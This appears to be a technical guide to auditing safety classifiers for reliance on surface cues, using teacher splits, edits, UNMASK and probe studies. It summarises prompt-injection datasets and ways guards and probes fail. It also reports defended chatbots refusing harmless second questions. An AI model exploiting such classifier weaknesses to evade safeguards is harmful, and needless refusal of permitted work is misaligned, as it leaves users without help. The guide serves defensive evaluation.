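3. **Split the test set by the teacher's hard prediction.** One part holds the texts the teacher gets right and the other holds its errors. Confidence plays no role, so nobody has to calibrate the teacher.
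4. **Relabel the teacher's errors.** Many of them may be annotators' mistakes.
5. **Compare the classifier's accuracy on the two parts.** A large drop on the teacher's errors is grounds for suspicion.
6. **Edit the cue.** Remove it from a text without changing the correct label, and see whether the decision changes.

### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose the company tests classifiers A and B on 1,000 texts, 300 of them harmful. The teacher receives only a list of alarming words and the length of each text, and it is right on 900. (Always answering "harmless" would be right on 700.)

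| Classifier | Teacher right (900 texts) | Teacher wrong (100 texts) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 891 (99.0%) | 45 (45%) | 936 (93.6%) |
| B | 850 (94.4%) | 86 (86%) | 936 (93.6%) |

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish A from B. Because there are only two classes, a classifier that gets an example wrong when the teacher also got it wrong has given the same answer as the teacher. A therefore agrees with the teacher on 55 of the teacher's 100 errors, and B agrees on 14.

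The 95% margin of error for a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ texts is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. On the teacher's errors, the margin is 10 percentage points for A and 7 for B, and the 41-point gap between them has a margin of about 12. So 100 teacher errors are plenty to tell A from B, but too few to tell A from a classifier that gets 50% of them right. With 25 teacher errors, the margins would double.

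### Wrong labels among the teacher's errors

These figures assume that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that 3% of them are wrong at random, and let $q$ be the share of texts for which the teacher picks the true class. The teacher matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.97q + 0.03(1-q) = 0.90$$

This gives $q \approx 0.926$. The teacher classifies 92.6% of the 30 mislabelled texts correctly, so about 28 of its correct answers are counted as errors. More than a quarter of the 100 "teacher errors" are therefore annotators' errors, and only about two mislabelled texts are among the other 900.

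A perfect classifier would disagree with all 28 of those labels and score 72% on the texts the teacher got wrong, which would look like a serious reliance on cues. If A classified all 28 correctly, it was wrong on 27 of the remaining 72 texts, an error rate of 38% instead of 55%.

B's result would be odd because its output differs from the recorded label on only 14 of the 100 texts, which means it reproduced at least 14 of the 28 wrong labels. A classifier can't predict random mistakes that well. Either the test set has fewer wrong labels than the company thinks, or the annotators made the same kinds of mistakes in the training data and B learned them.

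As a teacher becomes more accurate, label noise makes up a larger share of its apparent errors. Among the company's 1,000 training messages with "kill", a rule that labels every message "harmful" matches 980 of the labels. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random, about 10 of the 20 messages labelled "harmless" are really harmful. Anyone who tested a classifier on those 20 without rereading them would penalise it for correctly flagging harmful messages.

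At least two people should therefore relabel the teacher's errors, without seeing the recorded labels or any model's predictions, before anyone compares classifiers. It also helps to mix in an equal number of texts that the teacher got right, because labelers who know that every text is suspect will probably find too many mistakes.

### Why the split does not prove reliance

Even after relabelling, A may do badly on the teacher's errors for reasons unrelated to the cue. Suppose that 70 of the 100 errors are harmful texts with no alarming words and 30 are harmless texts that contain some. The 70 include veiled threats and coded requests, which a weak classifier would miss whether or not it relied on a word list. The 30 are better evidence of whether A relies on the cue, so the company should report the two kinds separately. But the 30 include crime reports and scenes from violent novels, which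 can look harmful for several reasons.

A good result is inconclusive too. When a model fails with part of the input, this rules out only the patterns it could have found in that part, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* using altered versions of SNLI. In one version, they made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, because it gets the same hypothesis with all three labels, but a full-input model can read the label from the premise. In another version, they put one code word in each sentence, chosen so that only the two words together reveal the label.

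The original SNLI has milder cues of this kind. A BERT model given only the hypothesis reached 70.1% accuracy. When Feng and colleagues added a single word, the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the first model had missed. One of these examples had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera". The right answer was "contradiction", and the most similar training examples included children smiling at cameras.

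The teacher's errors can therefore contain cues that the teacher never received. B's 86% suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on the word list or length, but it might follow a combination of wording and formatting.

When a classifier chooses among more than two classes, its errors can help show what caused them. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, overlaid textures on photographs of ten kinds of objects and trained simple classifiers on features from image models. In one condition, the texture matched the object in 75% of the training images. Accuracy was 91% on test images with the same match rate and 45% on images whose texture indicated the wrong class. On those mismatched images, the classifiers chose the texture's class 29% of the time and another wrong class 26% of the time, so nearly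 half of the errors did not follow the texture.

A harmful-or-harmless classifier can give only one wrong answer per example, so its errors can't be sorted this way. The alternative is to remove the cue. When Park and colleagues removed the texture, accuracy was 63%, 18 points higher than with a misleading texture. The classifiers got the other 37% wrong even without the texture, so the objects in those images were hard for them to recognise.

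### What an edit adds

Editing a text slightly and comparing the classifier's answers on both versions keeps most of what made the original difficult the same. One useful kind of edit removes the cue without changing the correct answer, such as changing "How do I kill a Python process?" to "How do I stop a Python process?", which is still harmless. Another keeps the cue but makes the correct answer "harmful", such as changing the original to "How do I kill a Python programmer?" A classifier that follows the word "kill" flags the original and the question about the programmer, but not the question with "stop". The second edit alone would not expose this classifier, because it correctly flags the edited question.

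The company can take a real threat and replace "kill my neighbour" with "end my neighbour's life". If the classifier then stops flagging it, relying on the word "kill" has been causing missed threats as well as false alarms.

Edits can introduce new cues. Srikanth and Rudinger, who tested RoBERTa on rewritten premises, took two precautions that are easy to copy. One of them wrote each edit, and the other labelled it without seeing the old or intended label. They also ran a bag-of-words model on the edited examples. It got 16% of the 300 SNLI edits right, and 24% of another 300 from a related task where guessing would give 50%. Simple word patterns therefore usually still pointed to the wrong answer after editing, so RoBERTa must have used something else to get roughly three quarters of the edits right.

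Some classifiers change their answers after almost any edit, so the company also needs control edits. Replacing "Python" with "Java" in the programmer's question should make no difference. If that swap changes decisions as often as replacing "kill" does, the classifier is unstable, and the result isn't evidence that it relies on "kill".

### UNMASK: screening first, then editing

Ravuru and Srivastava automate most of this in UNMASK. GPT-4o reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. On MNLI it proposed 625 patterns, and merging duplicates and discarding faulty code left 172. Each remaining pattern then had to be associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The ten best were used to test the classifiers.

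The screening test uses texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label. It compares how often the classifier predicts the cue's label on these texts and on texts without the cue. Suppose the company's classifier flags 60 of 200 harmless messages that contain "kill", and 200 of 2,000 harmless messages that don't. The rates are $r_1 = 0.30$ and $r_0 = 0.10$, and the rate for both groups together is $r = 260/2{,}200 = 0.118$. The test statistic is

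$$z = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}} = \frac{0.20}{0.0239} \approx 8.35$$

Ravuru and Srivastava require significance at the 1% level, which here means a $z$ above 2.33, so this result passes easily. The comparison group should contain only harmless messages. If it included real threats, the classifier would correctly flag them, which would raise $r_0$ and hide the effect of the word.

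Screening is a weak filter. On MNLI, all ten patterns passed it for both BERT and RoBERTa, but the edits later confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Harmless messages with "kill" differ from other harmless messages in their topics, so a classifier may flag a description of a video game because of the shooting in it rather than the word "kill". The MNLI screening also used training examples, some of which the classifiers may have memorised.

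Next, GPT-4o edits the pattern out. A second language model checks that the correct answer has not changed, and the line of code checks that the pattern is gone. A classifier counts as exploiting a cue if the edits lower its average probability for the cue's label by more than three percentage points and the drop is significant at the 1% level. On MNLI, the drops were 11 to 15 points for word overlap and about 8 for negation in the hypothesis. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label. A full run on MNLI cost about $10 in model fees.

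The evidence that neither model relied on the combination of "always" and "never" is weak because there were only 27 pairs to test. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by about 7 points, nearly as much as for negation. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test this small would miss an effect of that size about two-thirds of the time. They still think the models probably don't use the pattern, but a company that wants to show its classifier doesn't rely on a cue needs many more pairs.

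On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, both toxicity classifiers exploited all ten patterns, with drops of 24 to 67 points when edits removed them. Removing mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation caused drops of more than 40 points. This is alarming, even though several of these patterns overlap and the edits removed overlapping ones together. The largest drop came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which a toxicity classifier should probably use.

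Film reviews served as a negative control. Words like "excellent" and "terrible" strongly predict sentiment, yet removing them shifted BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 patterns tested counted as exploited. Presumably the edited reviews expressed the same opinion with different words, and BERT could classify from those equally well. This was one model and one training run, but it shows that the method doesn't flag every word that correlates with a label.

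### Gains and losses against a cue-only predictor

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, audited language models on a different classification task, judging why an AI agent failed. The judge reads a log of the agent's actions and identifies the faulty step. A good judge would check that step against the rest of the log, but many logs contain cues that reveal the faulty step without this check.

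Their audit compares each judge with a predictor that receives only a cue or a small part of the log. Gains, $G$, are the share of cases that only the judge gets right, and losses, $L$, are the share that only the predictor gets right. Cases where both are right or both are wrong cancel out, so

$$\text{accuracy of judge} - \text{accuracy of predictor} = G - L$$

In one benchmark of 163 failures, GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier that read one step at a time each found the faulty step in 82. Only 36 of these were the same failures, so each found 46 that the other missed. Their equal accuracy hid this difference, as well as the fact that GPT-4.1 was right on 57% of the cases the classifier missed, compared with 50% overall.

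The same count helps compare the company's two classifiers. Against the teacher, A has 45 gains and 9 losses, and B has 86 gains and 50 losses, so both have a net gain of 36 texts. A differs from the teacher on 54 texts, while B differs on 136 and makes more mistakes on texts where the cue gives the right answer.

Looking only at a model's gains over a simple rule can be misleading. On 168 logs from an agent that works with video, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors missed by a rule that always names the last step. But it also missed 39 errors that the rule found, so it did worse overall.

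The tie at 82 also depended on the mix of cases. Researchers had planted about two thirds of the errors, and agents had made the rest. The simple classifier did better on the planted errors (66% against 48%), and GPT-4.1 did better on the agents' own errors (55% against 20%). If the company generates part of its test set from templates, it should report scores on those texts separately from scores on real user messages.

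Xu and Gao also tested judges by changing a cue. In 310 of 311 logs from one agent, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, because of how researchers had accidentally set up the insertion. Judges fine-tuned on these logs reached at least 99.7% accuracy, about 41 points more than GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error in place, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, without this fine-tuning, lost 4 and 9 points. A classifier that reads each step separately, and so can't tell where the reasoning stops, also lost 9 points, so the added text explains only a small part of the larger losses.

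Surprisingly, at most 8.4% of the fine-tuned judges' answers moved to the last step, where the reasoning now ended. Loss of accuracy is a safer measure of dependence on the cue, because counting only the answers that followed it to its new position would suggest that these judges didn't use it, when they depended on it heavily.

### When nobody knows the cue

All of these tests require a suspected cue. UNMASK uses a language model to suggest cues, but only considers patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes most differences of topic or style. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) instead searches for cues in the classifier's internal representation.

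Just before its final layer, a classifier represents each text as a vector $v$. The method collects texts that the classifier correctly calls harmful and texts that it wrongly calls harmful. Because the classifier gives both groups the same answer even though their labels differ, they may share a feature that it relies on and shouldn't, such as the word "kill" in the threats and the programmer's question.

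To find such features, the method learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, and keeps only the part of $v$ that lies along them:

$$s = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v$$

The method adjusts $A$ until the final layer classifies texts from both groups as harmful using only $s$, with a penalty if $s$ moves too far from $v$. It does the same for "harmless". Finally, it retrains the final layer so that $s$ is no longer enough to predict the label.

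The search needs texts the classifier did not train on, because it makes too few errors on its training texts. Zheng and colleagues sort held-out texts by loss, treat the half of each class with higher loss as likely errors, and keep the most confident predictions in each half. On CivilComments, this raised a BERT classifier's accuracy on the worst group from 58.5% to 79.9%, while average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 88.5%. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.0% to 74.3%.

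These gains don't prove that the directions represent shortcuts. In a test on chest X-rays, even random directions helped somewhat. A direction that threats share with false alarms might represent something reasonable, such as the topic of violence. The method also produces unlabeled vectors, so the company couldn't tell from them that "kill" was the problem.

For an audit, the company could stop before retraining and rank its messages by how strongly $s$ alone points to "harmful". It could then read the top 50 and look for common features. Any feature it finds is a suspected cue, which it can test with the same edits as any other.

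### Test data that separates the cue from the label

An ordinary test set contains very few cue-contradicting texts. Only 20 of the company's 20,000 messages are harmless and contain "kill", so a random test set of 1,000 would include about one. Collecting 200 at random would mean labelling about 200,000 messages. Searching for them or writing them on purpose takes much less work.

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) does this for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Its 12,536 synthetic logs include 5,536 successful attacks and 4,000 ordinary harmless runs. Another 1,500 are failed attacks, in which the agent reads the hidden instruction and refuses to follow it. The last 1,500 are "hard negatives", harmless runs that look suspicious. In one, an email thread contains a request to forward a document to an audit address,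 but the address belongs to the user's own company.

At least one of 26 alarming terms appears in 97.3% of the hard negatives and 94.7% of the failed attacks, but in only 71.0% of the successful attacks. A detector that flagged every run containing one of these terms would flag nearly every hard negative. Testing it on ordinary harmless runs would reveal its reliance on them less clearly, because only 23.9% of those runs contain such a term.

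Pinjari and Saint-Germain also trained a simple classifier on six surface features, including the number of alarming terms and whether the agent contacted an outside address. It caught 55.4% of the attacks. Used as a cue-only teacher, it would supply 502 errors from the 1,881 test logs (371 missed attacks and 131 false alarms). Only 26 of the false alarms are hard negatives, because the classifier relies mainly on outside addresses, which few hard negatives contain. A company worried that its own classifier relies on alarming words should therefore give its teacher only those words.

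Deliberately written test data can introduce its own cues. About 75% of the hard negatives mention $5,000, so a detector could learn to treat that figure as a sign of harmlessness. The names are a bigger problem because the generation jobs for different categories often invented separate sets of fictional users and companies. Looking up which category a set belonged to in the training data was enough to identify attacks with 86.1% accuracy overall, and with at least 93% accuracy in four of the five domains. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend replacing the names or ensuring that no set of names appears in both the training and test data.

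As a quality check, they asked Llama 3.3, which had generated the logs, to review them. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, mostly because the content looked suspicious. But a manual check of 1,200 logs from all categories found 99.6% correctly labelled. Llama 3.3 had followed the cues that the hard negatives were meant to test. Current models are far stronger, but the company should still test any language model on a few dozen confirmed hard negatives before using it to correct labels.

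### When to call a classifier cue-driven

"Cue-driven" describes how a classifier makes decisions, so the evidence must show that its decisions change on texts that contradict the cue. A change in probability alone is not enough. An edit that lowers the probability of "harmful" from 0.95 to 0.92 would count towards UNMASK's three-point threshold, but the classifier would still flag the message.

Suppose the company takes the 200 harmless messages with "kill", relabels them to confirm they are harmless, and rewrites each one without the word. The classifier flagged 60 of the originals. After the rewrite, it stops flagging 42 of those and starts flagging 4 others, which leaves 22. The false-alarm rate has fallen by 19 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points because each message is compared with its own rewrite. In the control edits, which change some other word, 5 messages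 stop being false alarms and 4 become false alarms, a net change of half a point with a margin of about 3. The company can therefore call the classifier cue-driven, because the word itself causes most of the false alarms on these messages.

If the edit had stopped 8 false alarms and started 5, the rate would have fallen by 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The company would still have a problem, since the classifier flags nearly 30% of these messages, but the word "kill" would not be the main reason. The company could reasonably say that removing the word lowers the false-alarm rate by at most about 5 points.

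The company should decide before the test how large an effect matters, because a big enough test set will make even a trivial effect statistically significant. A threshold of 5 points would be reasonable. The company should also name the tested cue in its verdict, because a classifier that passes the test for "kill" may still follow "bomb", or flag long messages more often than short ones.

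## What tests of safety classifiers have found

Researchers have tested several kinds of safety classifiers for reliance on surface cues by comparing the classifier with a baseline given only the cues, editing the cues, or using datasets the classifier wasn't trained on. Hardly any of these studies score individual training examples, so they show which cues safety classifiers rely on, but not whether a teacher's scores would have identified the training examples responsible for that reliance.

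### Probes that follow the sentence pattern

A safety classifier can need little extra computation if it reuses a language model that is already processing the message. Each layer of the model represents the text as a list of numbers, and a probe is a small classifier trained on these lists. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmful requests came from public collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, with at most 500 from each collection. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new requests from the same collections.

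Wang and colleagues then trained naive Bayes classifiers that use only counts of words and short word sequences. These scored 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes may also rely on surface patterns.

The match in accuracy between the probe and the word counts is, on its own, very weak evidence that they rely on the same cues. A probe that perfectly detected harm itself would also score close to 100%, so it would match the word counts while relying on different cues.

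Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless requests, changing the sentence pattern but keeping the meaning. The table shows the probes' accuracy, in percent, on both versions.

| Model | Source of the requests | Harmless rewrite | Paraphrase of the rewrite |
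|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The correct answer for every rewrite is "harmless". An accuracy of 24.4% therefore means that the probe still called 75.6% of the rewrites harmful, even though the bomb had become bread. Over all the combinations of models and datasets, accuracy fell by 63 to 91 points. (A caption in the paper describes the same figures as high accuracy on the rewrites, which is misleading. If "harmful" were the correct answer, a low accuracy would mean that the probe had noticed the change in meaning.)

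The paraphrases are much stronger evidence because they are as harmless as the rewrites, yet the probes classified most of them correctly. The wording must therefore account for most of the errors. It is less clear which part of the wording matters, because a paraphrase changes the opening words, the sentence structure and odd phrases like "a bread" all at once, and may also move the text closer to the style of the harmless training examples.

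Single words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, the set that contains the programmer's question about killing a Python process.

Probes also failed on harmful requests from unfamiliar collections. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B, trained on Alpaca and a collection called ForbiddenQuestions, scored 99.4% on new requests from those two. It caught only 0.4% of the requests in AdvBench and 0.5% of those in HarmBench, though all of them are harmful. The probe may have learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of instructions.

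When Wang and colleagues asked the three models in the table whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly on at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes didn't capture this ability, and changing the layer they used made little difference. Replacing the usual probe with logistic regression or a small neural network didn't help much on the rewrites, where accuracy stayed between 23% and 30%.

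The naive Bayes classifier could serve as a ready-made cue-only teacher, but it may find very few low-scoring requests. If it is right on 95% of 1,000 requests, it gets only 50 wrong, and some of those will just be unusual. If none of the 50 is a harmless request that starts with "How to make", reweighting can't train the probe to recognize such requests, and someone has to write new examples.

### Recognising the dataset

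When training data comes from several sources, a classifier can use the source of an example as a shortcut. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the results of probes that detect attacks on language models. The data came from 18 public datasets, totaling about 105,000 prompts. Some datasets contain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) or prompt injections, and others contain ordinary emails and questions.

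A probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of 0.996 when trained and tested on random portions of the same datasets. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means the share of pairs in which the probe scored the harmless prompt above the attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

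The make-up of the data explains why the first figure is so high. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two similar ones, 11 contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. Fomin's counts imply that giving each prompt the more common label in its dataset, without using the prompt's text, would be right about 90% of the time. Ranking the prompts by the share of attacks in their dataset would give an AUC of about 0.97, which is higher than the probe's AUC on unfamiliar datasets.

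A probe can detect which dataset a prompt came from without being given the dataset's name. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source of each prompt from the model's internal features, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

Single-class datasets explain only part of the drop in accuracy. On five datasets with a real mixture of labels, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the probe had not trained on the dataset. In a comparison with the datasets' own test sets, the drop was 25.4 points for one dataset and 1.2 for another.

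More varied training data seems to help. Fomin's probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 90.8% of AdvBench after training on the 16 other datasets. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model, each trained on just two datasets, caught 15.2% and 41.7%. Part of the improvement probably comes from HarmBench, which resembles AdvBench and was among the 16. When Fomin left both out of training, accuracy on the two together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

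#### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin also looked for the features behind the gap. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal state down into many features, ideally one for each concept, and a linear probe gives each feature a weight. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with all the data and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

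A feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.03. It predicts attacks almost only because of that dataset. Fomin counted a feature as dataset-dependent if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were dataset-dependent on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma 3 27B (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

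Six of the 14 features on Llama were much more common in attacks than in harmless prompts. Someone who compared only how often each feature occurs under each label would have taken them for good evidence.

These features probably don't cause the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. The retention measure may also wrongly count some features as dataset-specific, because it takes the worst of many runs. If two features carry nearly the same information, leaving out a dataset can shift weight from one to the other even if neither is specific to that dataset.

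In a further experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the model's internal state that best identify the dataset. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one collection of malicious emails and fell by 34.4 points on a set of attacks on tool-using agents. The probe apparently uses some of the same information to recognise both datasets and attacks, so removing that information can raise or lower accuracy.

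#### What reweighting could use

Fomin tried seven remedies, and the best raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 0.7 points. Several reweighted the training data by dataset size, attack category or class. These gave every prompt in a group the same weight, so none tested scores for individual prompts.

Suppose a cue-only teacher sees only the name of each prompt's dataset and scores the prompt by the probability it gives the correct label. Every prompt in the 11 single-class datasets, which hold 61% of the total, would score 1. Only about 900 prompts, less than 1% of the total, would score below 0.1. These are the harmless prompts in BIPIA and WildJailbreak, two datasets that consist almost entirely of attacks. Giving them more weight might help a little, but the training data would still contain no harmless prompts in the style of AdvBench.

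A company that collects messages from several sources should therefore check that each source contains both labels before it considers weighting examples. It should also hold out each source in turn, training the classifier on the others and testing it on the one held out. For a probe, this takes minutes because each training run is small.

### Refusals in the training data of guard models

Some guard models judge a chatbot's response instead of the user's message. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted the labels in two datasets that developers use to train such guards. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, and none of the refusals is labeled harmful. In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labeled harmful. Guards trained on data like this tend to rely on refusal language to decide whether a response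 is harmful.

As with the 980 harmful messages that contain "kill", most of the labels are surely right, and the problem only appears in the counts.

Here a per-example score would mainly show a gap in the data. A cue-only teacher whose only input is whether the response is a refusal would give all 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix a score of 1, leaving no low-scoring refusals to weight more heavily. In GR-Train, the 114 exceptions would score about 0.006, and each would need a weight of 172 to balance the other refusals. Weighting them that heavily would be risky before someone has checked them, because if annotators mislabelled 0.5% of the refusals, about 100 of the exceptions would be mistakes.

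A third dataset, Aegis2, instead includes 5,200 added synthetic safe responses, many of which explain the possible harm, offer other help or steer the conversation elsewhere. Because many of these harmless responses are not plain refusals, refusal language is a less useful sign of harmlessness for a guard trained on them.

### Harmless inputs that prompt-attack defences reject

Developers mainly defend chatbots against prompt injection by fine-tuning them to disregard injected instructions or by putting a separate guard in front of them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested how often each kind of defence rejects harmless inputs.

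Each prompt in the test of the fine-tuned chatbots combined two unrelated, harmless exam questions. The table below shows the percentage of prompts each chatbot refused to answer when the questions came from MMLU, a collection covering 57 subjects. StruQ and SecAlign are published fine-tuning methods.

| Chatbot | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
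| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

The questions are the same kind in both positions, so position must be the cue. Refusals of the second question also rose on harder science questions, to between 34% and 74%. A chatbot that refuses nine second questions out of ten is useless to anyone who asks two things at once, although a defence that was a little more careful with an unrelated task late in a prompt would be reasonable, because many prompt injections look like that.

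Li and colleagues tested five guards on 113 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks, then removed those words and tested the guards again. The table shows the percentage of prompts each guard rejected in both tests, and the percentage it rejected among 3,978 ordinary harmless prompts.

| Guard | Ordinary prompts | With attack-associated words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
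| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that a single such word raises false rejections by 40 to 50 points. This is too strong, because those columns compare different prompts. The last two columns compare the same prompts with and without the words, and the results differ widely between guards. Removing the words lowered ProtectAI's rejections by 30 points, so it clearly relies on them. Lakera Guard's rejection rate is 49 points higher on prompts with these words than on ordinary prompts, but removing the words lowered it by only 11 points, so something else about these prompts must also cause rejections. Deepset's result changed by only one prompt because it rejects almost everything.

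Each cue needs its own teacher. One would receive only the list of words, and it would give low scores to harmless training prompts that contain them. The other would receive only the position of each instruction in the prompt. If neither teacher gives low scores to many harmless prompts, the training data did not teach the defence that harmless prompts can have these cues, and the developers know which prompts to add.

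### Why harmfulness loses to other features

A probe or guard may follow a surface cue because the cue predicts the label better than harmfulness does, but it may also follow the cue when both predict the label perfectly. A 2026 experiment tested which of two equally predictive features a classifier learns.

Suppose all the code in the training set is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. A classifier can then separate the two classes by language or by whether a text contains code. Testing it on English code and Spanish prose shows which it has learned. The experiment did this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, including language, capital letters, hedging, emotional tone, lying, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistake) and harmful advice. It tested each pair in both possible combinations, for a total of 1,326 contests. A language model wrote most of the texts and another checked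 them. The classifiers were a small 1.7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on each task, and probes on the same model.

The outcome of a contest is the average log-odds with which the classifier follows feature A instead of feature B on the test texts. It turned out that one number per feature, its strength $s$, predicts most outcomes:

$$d(A, B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

As with chess ratings, the difference between two strengths predicts the result. If language had a strength of 9 and harmfulness a strength of 3, the difference of 6 would mean that the classifier favours language by odds of about 400 to 1 ($e^6 \approx 403$). To test the formula, the researcher estimated the strengths without one pair and then predicted that pair's winner. The prediction was right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

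Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest. If most of the company's harmful messages happened to be in one language, the classifier would probably learn to detect the language instead of the harmfulness. Making the lies in a text more blatant hardly changed the results for the probes. Harmfulness became somewhat more competitive when the researcher fine-tuned a larger model, with 27 billion parameters.

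The details are uncertain, partly because an AI system carried out most of the work and the researcher didn't review its code in detail. The researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right, and worries most about how the texts were generated. The texts are also artificial, and each training set has one pair of perfectly correlated features. Real data usually has several overlapping cues, and results followed the ranking less closely in a test with six features at once.

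Shortcut scores are useful only when the training data contains exceptions to the link between two features. If the features are perfectly correlated, a teacher that recognises the language and one that recognises harm would give every training text the same score. In this experiment, the number of exceptions mattered more than their share of the training set. The company should therefore count its low-scoring messages as well as calculate their percentage. Twenty harmless messages with "kill" may be too few whether the training set holds 2,000 messages or 20,000.

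Adding one kind of exception didn't always solve the problem. In the example, this would mean adding English code to the training set and then testing on Spanish prose. Over all the pairs, the classifier handled the remaining combination correctly in 69% of cases. It failed consistently when the unwanted feature was much stronger than the intended one, and most of the failures involved lying and similar features. (Fine-tuned models and probes also often preferred different features, which matters if one of them is the teacher and the other the student.)

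### Safety benchmarks with images

Some models receive a photograph along with a request, and the safety of the request can depend on both. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the food in the photograph is fresh but dangerous if it is spoiled. Two teams audited the benchmarks that test such cases in November 2026.

Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found that image size predicts the safety label in the chat part of a benchmark called MSSBench. A rule that labels a case unsafe if the longest side of its image is more than 640 pixels is correct for 82.3% of the 1,200 cases. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. Two were about level with the rule, and the other four did worse. Image size predicts the label because the benchmark's safe images came from a standard photo collection and its unsafe ones from the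 web.

The results do not show that the commercial models use image size. None of them was clearly less accurate on the 212 cases where the rule fails. Barrios and Barrios also put all the images on a canvas of the same size and retested four open models. The two that were best at telling safe from unsafe cases hardly changed. The models had no opportunity to learn the rule because they had not trained on this benchmark, but a classifier trained on it could learn the rule.

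To remove the cue, Barrios and Barrios used something close to a shortcut score. They trained a cue-only classifier on file properties such as size, format and compression, and scored the images by cross-fitting. They then kept 88 pairs of safe and unsafe images that matched in size and that this classifier ranked incorrectly or couldn't rank. On these pairs, the size rule is no better than chance, while Claude Opus 5.5 still gets 92.0% right.

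The pairs were selected because the old classifier failed on them, so its failure didn't show that they were free of cues. The researchers therefore trained a new classifier on those pairs alone. It reached an AUC of about 0.60, which suggests that a weak cue is left. A company that removes or down-weights its high-scoring messages should likewise train a fresh teacher on what remains, to check whether the cue is gone or only the form of it that the old teacher detected.

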